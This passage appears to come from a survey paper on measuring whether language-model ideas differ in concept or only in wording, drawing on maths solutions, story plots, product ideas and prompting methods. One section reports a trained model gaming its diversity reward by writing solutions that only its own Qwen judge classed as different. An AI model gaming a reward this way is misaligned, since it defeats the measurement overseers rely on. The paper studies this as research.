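If people also respond to surface features, agreement with them is a poor test of whether a score measures concepts. Meincke and colleagues warn that sentence structure and length can influence human raters. Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but poor in quality, so they asked workers to rate one response's quality first, then ignore quality when rating diversity. Yang and colleagues cite design research in which experts paid more attention to how a product works, while novices relied more on surface features.

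The triples suggest that wording had little influence on the engineers. If the six kinds of triple were equally common, the engineers' majority chose the intended variant in 112 of 120 cases where the other variant echoed the source's wording, and in 100 of 120 where it did not. They disagreed with the intended choice most often when one variant kept the mechanism and the other kept the implementation or the supporting features. Some of them apparently gave those last two levels more weight than the researchers did. Crowdworkers with less training might still be more easily misled by wording.

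Researchers can reduce such disagreement by telling judges what to compare. A general instruction to ignore wording may not be enough. For example, *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) uses a rubric in which models rate the similarity of "underlying semantic concepts and ideas" from 0 to 100, but this single score combines subject matter, topic, ideas and context. The fee and the bonus in the traffic pool share a subject and a context, so a judge could reasonably rate their similarity as high or moderate.

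Zhong and colleagues asked judges whether two research ideas had the same problem, motivation, approach and research plan, considering each part as if the others were hidden. A shared topic or general family of techniques did not count as a match. On 40 pairs, the model judge agreed with the majority of three people 87.5% of the time on the problem and the same on the approach, but only 70% on the motivation and 72.5% on the plan. The model's repeated judgments agreed with one another 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the part.

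The sample contained about as many matches as non-matches, but in the full comparison between proposals and published papers, the model found the same overall idea in fewer than one in a thousand pairs. If even a small share of its "different" verdicts were wrong, it could have missed more repeated ideas than it found. The human check covered only about 20 "different" verdicts for each part.

Telling judges what kind of difference to look for does not always change their answers. Jain and colleagues gave one group of 11 people a definition of the relevant difference for each task and asked another 11 only whether a user would find the responses meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Tevet and Berant likewise gained little by asking about diversity of content instead of diversity in general. In both studies, people seem to have looked past wording without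 being told to. But neither study tested the choice between comparing ideas by approach and comparing them by broader family of approaches, where the engineers' judgments suggest that a definition would matter more.

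## How often does different wording hide the same approach?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that score the same outputs separately for wording and concept. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics. Because all the solutions they compared were correct, any two could differ only in method or presentation.

### Solutions to the same problem

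Lee and colleagues count two solutions as different approaches if they clearly differ in the mathematical tools they use (algebra or geometry, for example), the way they set up the problem, or their viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Differences in notation, layout and level of detail don't count.

They tested this definition on 80 pairs of model-written solutions to 20 problems. For each problem, they picked two pairs that they thought shared an approach and two that they thought did not. Two graduate students then labelled each pair without seeing the researchers' choices. The students agreed on 80% of pairs, a kappa of roughly 0.6 because the sample was about evenly divided. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

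The researchers compared these labels with two standard scores, the overlap of two-word sequences and the cosine distance between embeddings. Both scores sometimes rated solutions that shared an approach as diverse and solutions with different approaches as similar. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant, the quantity under the root sign in the quadratic formula, but did the algebra differently. A third used another method, with notation close to the second's. Both scores rated the first and second solutions as more diverse than the second and third.

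Correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, which is part of the difficulty. Six solutions to a problem about a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15 all start by using the same theorem to split one side into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then apply a standard formula, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. For the median problem in the study, the average word in a solution appeared in 61% of the correct solutions. The scores separated approaches less well on problems with more of this shared text.

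The researchers made small changes to solutions without changing the approach, such as rewriting $y=mx+b$ as $mx-y+b=0$. These changes moved solutions with the same approach farther apart than solutions with different approaches.

To study more solutions, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group them by approach. It matched the final human label on 85% of the 80 pairs, which leaves 12 errors. Only two were among the 64 pairs on which both students had agreed, so the other ten were among the 16 disputed pairs. The model is therefore accurate on clear cases but not on borderline ones.

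The researchers then used each diversity score to compare two sets of four solutions, checking whether the set with more approaches scored higher. The scores did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. This was true even of a score that uses a language model to break each solution into steps before embedding them. These scores can often detect when a pool repeats a single method, but they are a poor measure of how many methods a varied pool contains.

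### Training that adds wording but not approaches

Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which tends to make the solutions less varied. Some training methods add a second reward for diversity. Lee and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three such rewards and counted the approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem. The table averages three training runs per method.

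| What the training rewards | Accuracy on olympiad problems | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15% | 2.30 |
| Correct answers only | 28% | 1.71 |
| Correct answers and distant embeddings | 26% | 1.69 |
| Correct answers and different wording | 29% | 1.61 |
| Correct answers and different equations | 29% | 1.75 |

All four kinds of training reduced the number of approaches. The three diversity rewards did not clearly preserve more approaches than rewarding correct answers alone, because the differences between methods were about as large as those between runs. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also found fewer approaches after every kind of training.

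The reward for different wording did increase the variety of wording. To find out where the increase came from, the researchers split the average distance between solutions into two parts. If $\alpha$ is the share of pairs with the same approach, and $\mu_{\text{same}}$ and $\mu_{\text{diff}}$ are the average distances for pairs with the same and different approaches, then

$$D=\alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{diff}}$$

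The score $D$ can rise because fewer pairs share an approach, which lowers $\alpha$, or because the model words the same approach in more ways, which raises $\mu_{\text{same}}$. Between training steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the increase in $D$ came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach.

Rewarding the number of approaches directly did not work either. In another experiment, a Qwen model grouped solutions by approach during training, and solutions in smaller groups earned a larger reward. The number of approaches fell by 18% (from 2.03 to 1.66) when judged by the Qwen model, and by 38% (from 2.30 to 1.43) when judged by GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training. The trained model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge classified as different. A concept-based score can therefore also become misleading once a model is trained to increase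 it, although the researchers tested this on only one size of model.

Losing approaches can reduce accuracy. When a related model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, made 16 attempts at each problem, the majority answer was right 58% of the time if all the attempts followed one approach and 65% if they were split among four.

### Repeated plots

Stories have no correct answer, so they leave more room for variety. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a short story by Franz Kafka in which a man lost on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 endings resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. The policeman directs him across a square in one ending and past an old library in another, but tells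 him to take the second left in both.

To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues divided 100 stories into short segments. At each point in a story, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations from the text so far. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained a plot element similar to a given later segment, ignoring names and specific objects. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of continuations from point $j$ that echo segment $i$, the segment's uniqueness is

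$$SG_i=-\frac{\sum_{j<i}\lambda^{j}\log p_{ij}}{\sum_{j<i}\lambda^{j}},\qquad \lambda=0.9$$

A plot element that the model keeps producing gets a low score. Repeats that appear early in the story lower the score most, because the model had less text to lead it to that element.

Segments written by GPT-4 and Llama 3 had much lower uniqueness scores than those in human-written stories with the same openings. When a model paraphrased ten human stories, their average score fell by only 4%. But the stories' ranking changed somewhat (the rank correlation between the original and paraphrased versions was 0.75), so the score is not completely independent of wording.

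Xu and colleagues also had four people judge whether 20 pairs of segments shared a plot element. GPT-4's judgments had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average human answer, compared with 0.50 for embeddings and 0.33 for self-BLEU. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 pairs. A rough 95% interval for the embedding correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.33.

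### Repeated questions

Two texts can also have the same structure but different content. Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *QUDsim*, compare texts by the implicit questions they answer, such as why someone kept a secret. Their method works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o divides each text into segments and removes names and other specifics.
2. It writes one or two general questions that each segment answers.
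3. For each question, it finds every sentence in the other text that helps to answer it.
4. The program computes what share of those sentences falls in a particular segment, averages this over the questions, and combines the results from both directions into a similarity score.

In one test, the researchers asked for a story in which the head of NASA tells the incoming president why the flat Earth is a secret. A second prompt replaced the flat Earth with an Earth at the centre of the solar system. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered both prompts with nearly the same plot: a leader receives a briefing, learns how and why officials hid the truth, and reflects on the burden of preventing social upheaval. GPT-4o's story for the first prompt followed the same outline. A person given the same prompt wrote the story as a series of memories, so the prompt did not dictate the structure.

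Namuduri and colleagues compared QUDsim, their method, with human judgments on 3,584 pairs of segments from 100 texts. They report F1, which combines the share of predicted matches that are right with the share of true matches found. F1 was 0.38 for QUDsim, 0.30 for single-word overlap and 0.29 for embeddings. All three scores are low. The comparison also favours QUDsim, because the human labels came from people answering QUDsim's own questions about the texts. This makes it a better test of whether GPT-4o can stand in for human readers than of whether QUDsim measures structure best.

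When two models answered the same prompt, their texts mostly shared short stretches of structure. In texts of roughly six segments, each pair had on average about one run of two matching segments (0.8 to 1.2), but only about 0.1 runs of four. Shared structure also doesn't always mean a shared idea. For example, most obituaries explain what someone achieved, however different the lives they describe.

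### Four combinations of wording and concept

Two texts can be alike in wording, in concept, in both or in neither. The table gives an example of each combination from the mathematics and story experiments.

| | Same concept | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | Two GPT-4 endings in which the policeman says to go two blocks and turn left | Two solutions with similar notation but different mathematical methods |
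| **Different wording** | Two solutions that both use the discriminant but differ in their algebra | Kafka's ending, in which the policeman refuses to help, and a GPT-4 ending in which he gives directions |

Comparing wording gives the right answer in the top-left and bottom-right cells and the wrong one in the other two. Deng and colleagues' smart kettlebell and smart jump rope also belong in the top-right cell if they count as different concepts. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), which tests a way to steer models away from common answers, acknowledges that its embedding scores cannot distinguish different ideas from different ways of expressing the same idea.

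How much these errors matter depends on how many pairs fall in each cell. If new concepts nearly always come with new wording, and repeated concepts with repeated wording, a score based on wording will measure conceptual diversity well.

### When wording and concepts vary together

In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) had ten models write ten analogies for each of several hundred sentences. They used GPT-4o-mini to reduce each analogy to its domain, the field or area of life it drew on, then scored the diversity of the full analogies and of the domain names. The two scores had a strong positive correlation across models, prompts and sampling methods.

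This correlation suggests that a method that produces more varied sentences usually draws on more varied domains too, which supports using scores that are easy to compute. Part of the correlation, though, comes from Shen and colleagues using the same formulas for both scores. If a model extracts "car repair" from one analogy and "vehicle maintenance" from another, the domain score rises although the domain is the same.

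Even with a perfect correlation between methods, there could be many errors on single pairs. Suppose that same-concept pairs have an average distance of 0.40 and different-concept pairs average 0.50. If distances in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.14, a random same-concept pair will look more diverse than a random different-concept pair 31% of the time.

If one method repeats a concept in 60% of its pairs and another does so in 30%, the formula for $D$ gives average distances of 0.44 and 0.47. Over thousands of pairs, errors on single pairs cancel out and these averages barely fluctuate, so the score almost always ranks the two methods correctly.

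They cancel only if a method changes how often concepts repeat without changing how much their wording varies. Suppose the first method starts to vary the wording of its repeated concepts more, which raises their average distance from 0.40 to 0.48. Its overall average becomes 0.49, and it looks more diverse than the second method even though it still repeats concepts twice as often. The reward for different wording had a similar effect on the mathematical solutions.

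Shen and colleagues' results contain such reversals. As a further check, they had GPT-4o-mini group each set of ten analogies by domain, and people agreed with the grouping in 95% of sampled cases. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one of the three datasets.

| Method | Sentence diversity | Domain groups in ten analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.355 | 2.10 |
| Prompt that asks for creative, diverse domains | 0.564 | 3.24 |
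| Standard prompt, temperature 1.5, top-p sampling | 0.613 | 2.24 |

Top-p sampling leaves out the least likely tokens. Combined with the higher temperature, it raised sentence diversity by 73% over the standard prompt but raised the number of groups by only 7%. The prompt that asked for diverse domains raised the number of groups by 54% but produced lower sentence diversity than top-p sampling did.

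The same reversal occurs with top-k sampling, a related setting that draws only from the most likely tokens (here the top 20). The published results cover five open models on three datasets. In 13 of the 15 combinations, top-k sampling at a temperature of 1.5 gave more varied sentences than the diversity prompt but fewer groups, although some of the differences are tiny. Sentence diversity is therefore a poor guide for choosing between changing the prompt and changing the sampling settings.

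### The rates that are known

The mathematics results give a lower limit on the share of solution pairs that repeat an approach. Even if 16 solutions are spread as evenly as possible over an average of 2.30 approaches, at least 41% of the pairs share one. With the 1.61 approaches left after training with the wording reward, at least 67% do. For the Kafka story, at least 28% of all pairs of GPT-4's endings send the man down the same turning. Some of these pairs may also have similar wording, so the figures cover all repetition, not only repetition hidden by different wording.

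Another way to measure this is to count how often a diversity score rates two solutions that use the same approach as more diverse than two that use different approaches. Lee and colleagues chart this for mathematics but don't state the percentages. Embeddings did worst for all three models that wrote the solutions, and overlap of two-word sequences did best for two of them.

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) tested how well automatic scores detect when two programs use the same algorithm. The study used 700 pairs of programs, each pair written by people to solve the same problem. Six language models rated how similar the algorithms in each pair were, and the researchers took the majority rating as correct. They measured each score by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random same-algorithm pair as more similar than a random different-algorithm pair. An embedding model made for code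 had an AUC of 0.686, so it got about 31% of these comparisons wrong. A score based on graphs of each program's structure got 42% wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong. Training the embedding model on other pairs labelled by language models reduced its error rate to 27%.

Of the 700 pairs, 200 were chosen to include difficult cases, which could have raised the error rate. But the embedding model still got 29% wrong on a separate random sample of 100 pairs.

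Programs, unlike ideas in prose, can also be compared by running them. Jangra and Muresan report results for a small set of hand-picked pairs. Their embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.97 to programs that behave alike despite different text, and 0.89 to programs that reach the same result in different ways, such as two sorting algorithms. A method that runs both programs and compares their intermediate steps scored the same pairs at 1.00 and 0.46, but it works only for problems whose steps it can trace.

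For design ideas, the error rate of plain embeddings was 48% on Yang and colleagues' triples, many of which had deliberately misleading wording.

These figures can't be combined into a general rate because each depends on how the researchers chose the pairs and how broadly they grouped them. In the Kafka endings, "second left" and "second right" are two concepts when grouped by direction, but one when grouped by whether the policeman refuses to help. Rios-Sialer describes the same dependence on chosen features for diversity scores in general.

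The task also limits how many approaches are available. Lee and colleagues looked for problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out. Only 9 of 1,319 grade-school problems (0.7%) qualified, compared with 49% of olympiad problems. A model may therefore repeat an approach on a grade-school problem just because there are few ways to solve it.

The human labels are also least reliable for pairs whose text differs most, which are the ones that could hide a shared approach. Jangra and Muresan cite an earlier study in which people judged whether two programs used the same algorithm. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.58 when turning one program into the other took between 100 and 500 edits, but 0.25 when it took more.

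### Assumptions that every idea shares

A shared framing is harder to detect than a shared approach because coders usually create labels by noticing differences. Every idea in the traffic pool assumes that the problem is peak demand, so no difference between the ideas would lead a coder to label that assumption.

GPT-4's endings to the Kafka story show how this could happen. A coder who saw only those endings could sort them by which turn the man is told to take or by whether the policeman walks with him. "The policeman helps" would seem like part of the scene rather than a choice by the writer. In Kafka's own ending the policeman doesn't help, which reveals the choice, but most idea pools don't include a contrasting example like this.

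Statistical estimates of unseen categories, such as Chao1, don't solve the problem. Chao1 extrapolates from categories that occur only once or twice, so it adds nothing to the count if all 100 ideas share one framing. Rarity scores have a similar limit if they compare each idea only with others from the same model. *IDEAFix* (2026), a framework for testing prompts meant to free models from familiar ideas, defines an idea's rarity as its distance from all the ideas that a model produced for the task under different prompts. An assumption shared by all of those ideas would not lower any of their rarity scores.

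It is easy to measure how often ideas share a framing once someone has named it, though thinking of an alternative is hard. If none of 100 independent ideas departs from the framing, the source probably departs from it less than about 3% of the time, since a higher rate would usually have produced at least one exception.

The alternative therefore has to come from outside the pool. Researchers can collect answers from people, ask an expert to list the assumptions a solution could reject, or change the prompt. Gemini's responses to two different premises both included the burden of preventing upheaval, which suggests that the theme came partly from the model.

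Asking a second model is easier but may not help much. Xu and colleagues rescored Llama 3's stories using continuations by GPT-4 instead of Llama 3's own. If the two models tended to write different plots, the uniqueness scores should have risen a lot. They rose by only 0.6 points on television plot summaries and 1.6 on stories from a writing forum, while the gap between human and Llama 3 stories was more than 6 points.

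## Are models' ideas less diverse than people's?

In most comparisons so far, a model that gets the same plain prompt in every session produces a less diverse pool of ideas than people do. The size of the gap depends on the task, the diversity score and how the researchers collect the ideas. Some prompts close the gap, and one combination of prompts makes the model's ideas more diverse than people's.

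### Why a score needs a human baseline

A *human baseline* is the diversity of the ideas that unaided people produce for the same task. Without one, a low diversity score could reflect the task instead of the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, give the example of the phrase "as busy as a", which people would often complete the same way too. A model that answered "bee" in 95 of 100 sessions might be no less diverse than people.

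The two pools must also be comparable. People and models need the same instructions, because a hint such as "avoid the obvious" could widen either pool. The pools need equal numbers of ideators, because a larger group usually covers more categories. Each ideator should contribute the same number of ideas.

In the fitness-product data from Deng and colleagues, the diversity gap between people and GPT-4o depends on how many ideas each ideator contributes. Their pairwise score counts how many of three content labels differ between two ideas. For people, it averaged 2.39 on first ideas and 2.40 on all ten. For GPT-4o, it averaged 1.55 on first ideas and 2.05 on all ten. The gap is therefore 0.84 with one idea per ideator and 0.35 with ten.

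Participants who secretly use a chatbot can spoil a human baseline. Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people and excluded those who spent more than 10% of the session away from the survey page, which left 99. Schaeffer and colleagues collected crowdworkers' responses to three prompts in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them and so did not use them as a baseline.

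### Measuring crowding against people

Azad and Baten build the human baseline into the score itself. They start with a function $K$ that rates the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1. For a given task, they average it over pairs of human outputs $h,h'$ and, separately, over pairs of model outputs $a,a'$:

$$\kappa^H=\mathbb{E}[K(h,h')],\qquad \kappa^A=\mathbb{E}[K(a,a')]$$

*Excess crowding* is the amount by which the model's average exceeds the human average, and the *diversity ratio* compares what is left over:

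$$\Delta=\max(0,\;\kappa^A-\kappa^H),\qquad \rho=\frac{1-\kappa^A}{1-\kappa^H}$$

At a ratio of 1, or parity, the model's outputs are no more alike than people's. At 0.5, they are on average half as far apart as people's. Neither formula compares a person's idea with a model's, so a model could reach parity with ideas that no person would propose.

For their main results, Azad and Baten use embeddings and set $K$ to $(1+\cos)/2$, which converts cosine similarity to a number between 0 and 1. Random pairs of smartphone slogans by GPT-5.4 had an average similarity of about 0.93, compared with 0.60 for slogans by two random people. Excess crowding was therefore 0.33, and the ratio was only 0.18.

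The human data came from three sources. Reddit users had written 87 very short stories in response to three prompts, 109 people had listed 3,047 unusual uses for five objects, and 95 people wrote 659 slogans for the study. Each model produced 50 outputs per prompt or object, one per request.

| Task | What the similarity compares | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
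| Stories | Embeddings of the full text | 0.372 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Stories | Embeddings of plot synopses | 0.509 | 0.594 | 0.519 |
| Slogans | Embeddings | 0.179 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Object uses | Embeddings | 0.526 | 0.309 | 0.645 |
| Object uses | Whether two ideas share a concept | 0.866 | 0.715 | 0.938 |

Every ratio is below 1, but the order of the models changes with the task. Claude came closest to people on stories and slogans but was furthest from them on object uses, so a model's ratio on one task is a poor predictor of its ratio on another.

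The last two rows don't show that most of GPT-5.4's gap on object uses came from wording, because ratios based on different similarity functions are not on the same scale. The last row compares how often two ideas propose different uses, which most pairs of human ideas probably do. Suppose two people's ideas match 2% of the time and two of a model's ideas match 14% of the time. The ratio is then 0.86/0.98, or 0.88, which is close to parity even though people's ideas are as varied as 50 equally common uses and the model's as only seven.

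The two rows for stories are easier to compare because they use the same encoder and formula. GPT-5.4 wrote all the synopses, including those of the human stories, so both pools shared a style. The ratios rose but stayed far below 1, which suggests that the models repeated plots as well as prose.

The human and model samples aren't fully comparable for slogans and object uses. Each person listed several ideas, and the analysis drew one at random from each list, so the human sample includes later ideas, while the models gave one idea per request and so contributed only first ideas. If these models resemble GPT-4o in the fitness study, this difference makes them look less diverse than they would if they also wrote lists. The full-text story results, where the ratios were all below 0.5, don't have this problem because each author wrote one story.

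Azad and Baten also use excess crowding to estimate how much distinctiveness a person loses when $X$ others use the same model:

$$\text{share lost}=1-e^{-X\Delta}$$

For GPT-5.4's slogans, the formula gives 28% with one other user and 96% with ten. It treats $\Delta$ as the chance of an extra overlap between two people's outputs, which makes sense when $K$ records whether two ideas share a concept. With embeddings, however, $\Delta$ is a difference between two average similarities, so the 96% illustrates how crowding could grow but is not a measured probability.

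### First ideas and fixation

Deng and colleagues matched their groups more closely. In their first experiment, the 99 people and the 99 GPT-4o sessions could see their own earlier ideas as they wrote. Two more groups of 99 sessions received personas. One group played well-known fitness entrepreneurs, such as a co-founder of the exercise-bike company Peloton. The other played ordinary characters, such as an award-winning ink chemist, drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000.

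| Ideators | Category combinations in 990 ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea within a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, entrepreneur personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

The plain prompt falls short mainly in the first ideas it produces. Ordinary personas almost closed that gap, but they also increased fixation, because the persona stays in the prompt and influences every later idea. For example, the tenth product from an ink chemist persona still reflects that profession.

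The entrepreneurs worked less well even though they are more famous for original products. Deng and colleagues suggest that texts often mention such people together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. The selection may also matter, since the entrepreneurs were all chosen for their connection to fitness, while the ordinary characters had varied backgrounds.

Some of the human variety may come from people reading the task loosely. One human answer quoted in the paper, "Eat plenty of fruit every day", is advice rather than a product. Answers like this can add categories to the human pool that a model following the instructions closely would not produce, but a firm might not want that kind of diversity.

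The gap has not disappeared in newer models. Deng and colleagues conclude that the problem is growing as models advance, because first ideas from gpt-5.6-sol covered only about half as many categories as GPT-4o's. But in their own results, first ideas from Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 9.1 categories, slightly more than GPT-4o's. Over all 990 ideas, both newer models still covered fewer combinations than GPT-4o (68 for gpt-5.6-sol and 63 for Gemini). Gemini's narrower range came from later in the session, when it added 0.90 new categories per idea. Ordinary personas raised the totals to 198 and 215, close to the human total of 208.

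### Drafting a list before writing the ideas

Unlike personas, *list-then-revise* prompting addresses fixation. The model drafts a list of short titles, revises them to be bolder and more different, and then writes the descriptions. Papers often call this chain-of-thought prompting, a broader term for asking a model to work in steps.

Meincke and colleagues tested it in January 2024 as one of 35 ways to ask GPT-4 for student products. They measured the average cosine similarity in pools of 100 ideas, where lower values mean more diversity:

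| Source of ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 |
| List-then-revise prompt | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" persona | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs persona | 0.368 |
| Plain prompt | 0.377 |
| Prompt reporting the similarity of existing ideas | 0.432 |

List-then-revise prompting nearly matched the students, while telling the model how similar its existing ideas were gave the worst result. However, each student pool combined ideas from many people, while most of the model pools came from a single session, which Meincke and colleagues believed favoured the students. Comparing one session with one student would probably have narrowed the gap, but comparing many sessions with many students might have widened it, since separate sessions tend to repeat one another's ideas.

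Meincke and colleagues also tested how soon a prompt stops producing new ideas. They generated about 1,200 ideas in one session with each of two prompts and counted an idea as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier idea was at least 0.8. Repeats made up 13.8% of the ideas from the plain prompt and 11.7% of those from the list-then-revise prompt.

From these counts they estimated the total supply of ideas, much as ecologists estimate how many fish are in a pond from how often they catch the same one. If a prompt can produce $T$ ideas, all equally likely, then $N$ draws should contain about

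$$U=T\left(1-e^{-N/T}\right)$$

different ones. For list-then-revise, $N$ is about 1,200 and $U$ about 1,060, which gives a $T$ of roughly 4,700. Their estimate for the plain prompt was 3,700.

Both totals are rough. Some ideas are more likely than others. In one sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker appeared 30 times each. Popular ideas like these repeat early, which makes the estimated supply too small. When the 0.8 threshold misses an idea repeated in different words, it makes the estimate too large.

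The benefit of list-then-revise also faded within a session. Until about the 750th idea, its new ideas were less similar to earlier ones than the plain prompt's were. After that, the difference was negligible. Combining prompts might help more, since Meincke and colleagues found little overlap between the first 50 ideas from different prompts.

In Deng and colleagues' second experiment, people followed the list-then-revise procedure too. Each of the 83 participants wrote ten short summaries on one page, then revised and expanded them to be more distinct. The table compares groups of 83 ideators, with 830 ideas per group.

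| Ideators | Combinations, one idea at a time | Combinations, list-then-revise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

Without personas, the procedure raised GPT-4o's rate of new categories from 1.02 to 1.35 per idea, but it hardly changed people's rate. With both the procedure and ordinary personas, GPT-4o produced 22% more combinations than people working normally and 30% more than people who followed a similar procedure. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with gpt-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also exceeded the human total when given both.

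Most of the gain seems to come from drafting all the ideas together. In a further test, GPT-4o revised ten ideas it had written one at a time, and the number of combinations rose only from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them. The early ideas had already shaped the later ones before the revision. Short titles leave less text to influence the ideas that follow.

Deng and colleagues showed that a model can cover more kinds of product than people do, but they did not measure the quality of the products. An impractical product can add a new combination as easily as a good one, and a prompt that asks for bolder ideas may produce more of both. A firm would still need to find out whether the extra kinds of product are worth developing.

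### Other ways to widen a model's range

Azad and Baten also tested personas on their three tasks. They described 32 personalities by combining high and low levels of five traits, and included one description with each request. The diversity ratio rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the average increase across all nine was 0.29. The ratio rose most for GPT-5.4's slogans, from 0.18 to 0.93, and fell slightly for its object uses, from 0.53 to 0.51.

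Raising the temperature helped less. The ratio was higher at the highest temperature than at the lowest in all nine combinations, but only by 0.13 on average. These results are less precise because each setting had only ten outputs per prompt or object.

The persona gains were measured with embeddings, so their cause is uncertain. The models were instructed to let the personality influence a slogan's style and tone as well as the creative choice. A cautious persona and an outgoing one could phrase the same selling point differently, which would raise the ratio without adding a concept. Deng and colleagues' labels are better evidence that personas can change what a model proposes, although their personas described jobs and interests rather than personality traits.

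Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar difference between embeddings and labels when they reworded a prompt. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain prompt and five alternatives, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. For each topic, they computed the *effective rank* of the response embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. They also had a language model label the main idea of each response.

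The poet prompt raised the average effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not a statistically significant difference. The most common idea's share of the responses that could be labelled fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of responses without a clear label rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Some of those may have been the most unusual metaphors, in which case the labels understate the increase in diversity. On this evidence, the prompt changed the embeddings far more than it changed the number of identifiable ideas.

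### Does using several models help?

If one model keeps returning to the same ideas, asking several models helps only if they favour different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Within a single model, the average similarity of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, it was still 0.71 to 0.82.

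Some overlaps were verbatim. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases. For each request, Jiang and colleagues found the 50 responses most similar to one another. On average, these came from about eight models.

Randomly paired responses to different requests had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. The figures look extreme by comparison partly because the random pairs differ in topic. Two texts about phone cases will resemble each other more than a text about phone cases resembles one about oxygen, whoever writes them. The current version of the paper says that the random pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

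For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues examined responses from 43 of the original project's models. They found pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was about 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when clustering did. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that the original paper treats as a sign of convergence. In that paper, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety.

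Much of the measured similarity therefore arises because the responses answer the same request. The remaining difference indicates that models sometimes repeat ideas, but people do too, and neither study measured how often.

Labels give a clearer picture of responses to one request, which asked for a metaphor involving time. A river appeared in 90% of the 2,150 responses from the 43 models. It also appeared in 81% of 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 other models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, using a slightly different prompt. Additional models in either pool would probably have used rivers too. People's answers might also be concentrated, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the original argument, because it was among the least diverse of the 12 topics.

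Unlike these studies, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares models with people. The researchers gave creativity tests to a group of different models and to people, then measured how much the answers varied within each group. The models' answers varied much less, even after the researchers controlled for similarities between models and for differences in how people and models structure their answers. At least on these tests, using many models instead of one does not produce as much variety as people do.

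*IDEAFix*, a more recent paper on innovation tasks, also found that models from different providers proposed similar solutions, many of them digital or technological, even when better prompts made individual ideas more novel.

Mixing models can still help a little. Suppose $M$ models contribute equally to a large pool, with an average similarity of $s_w$ within a model and $s_b$ between models. The average for the whole pool is

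$$s=\frac{1}{M}s_w+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)s_b$$

If $s_w$ is 0.82 and $s_b$ is 0.76, which are plausible values given Jiang and colleagues' results, using five models lowers the average from 0.82 to 0.77. Adding more similar models could never bring it below 0.76, so the choice of models matters more than their number.

For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 16 models write marketing ideas for 100 brands, with ten responses to each request. Mistral Large's responses had a limited range, but they were consistently far from the other models'. A team choosing models by their individual diversity scores might leave it out, although it could widen a mixed pool more than a model with a higher score. The distances between models also grew when the request was for "wild ideas", so the prompt affects how much mixing models helps.

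Bhat and colleagues measured distance with embeddings, so Mistral's responses could be far from the others because of their style. Before adding a model for its variety, a team could label the concepts in a sample of its ideas and count how many are missing from the rest of the pool.

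## Does writing with a model make texts say the same things?

In most experiments, different people's texts become more alike when they write with a model. It is less clear whether the writers then make the same points or only phrase different points in similar ways. Writers still choose what to ask the model for and what to keep, so their finished texts need not be as alike as the model's own outputs.

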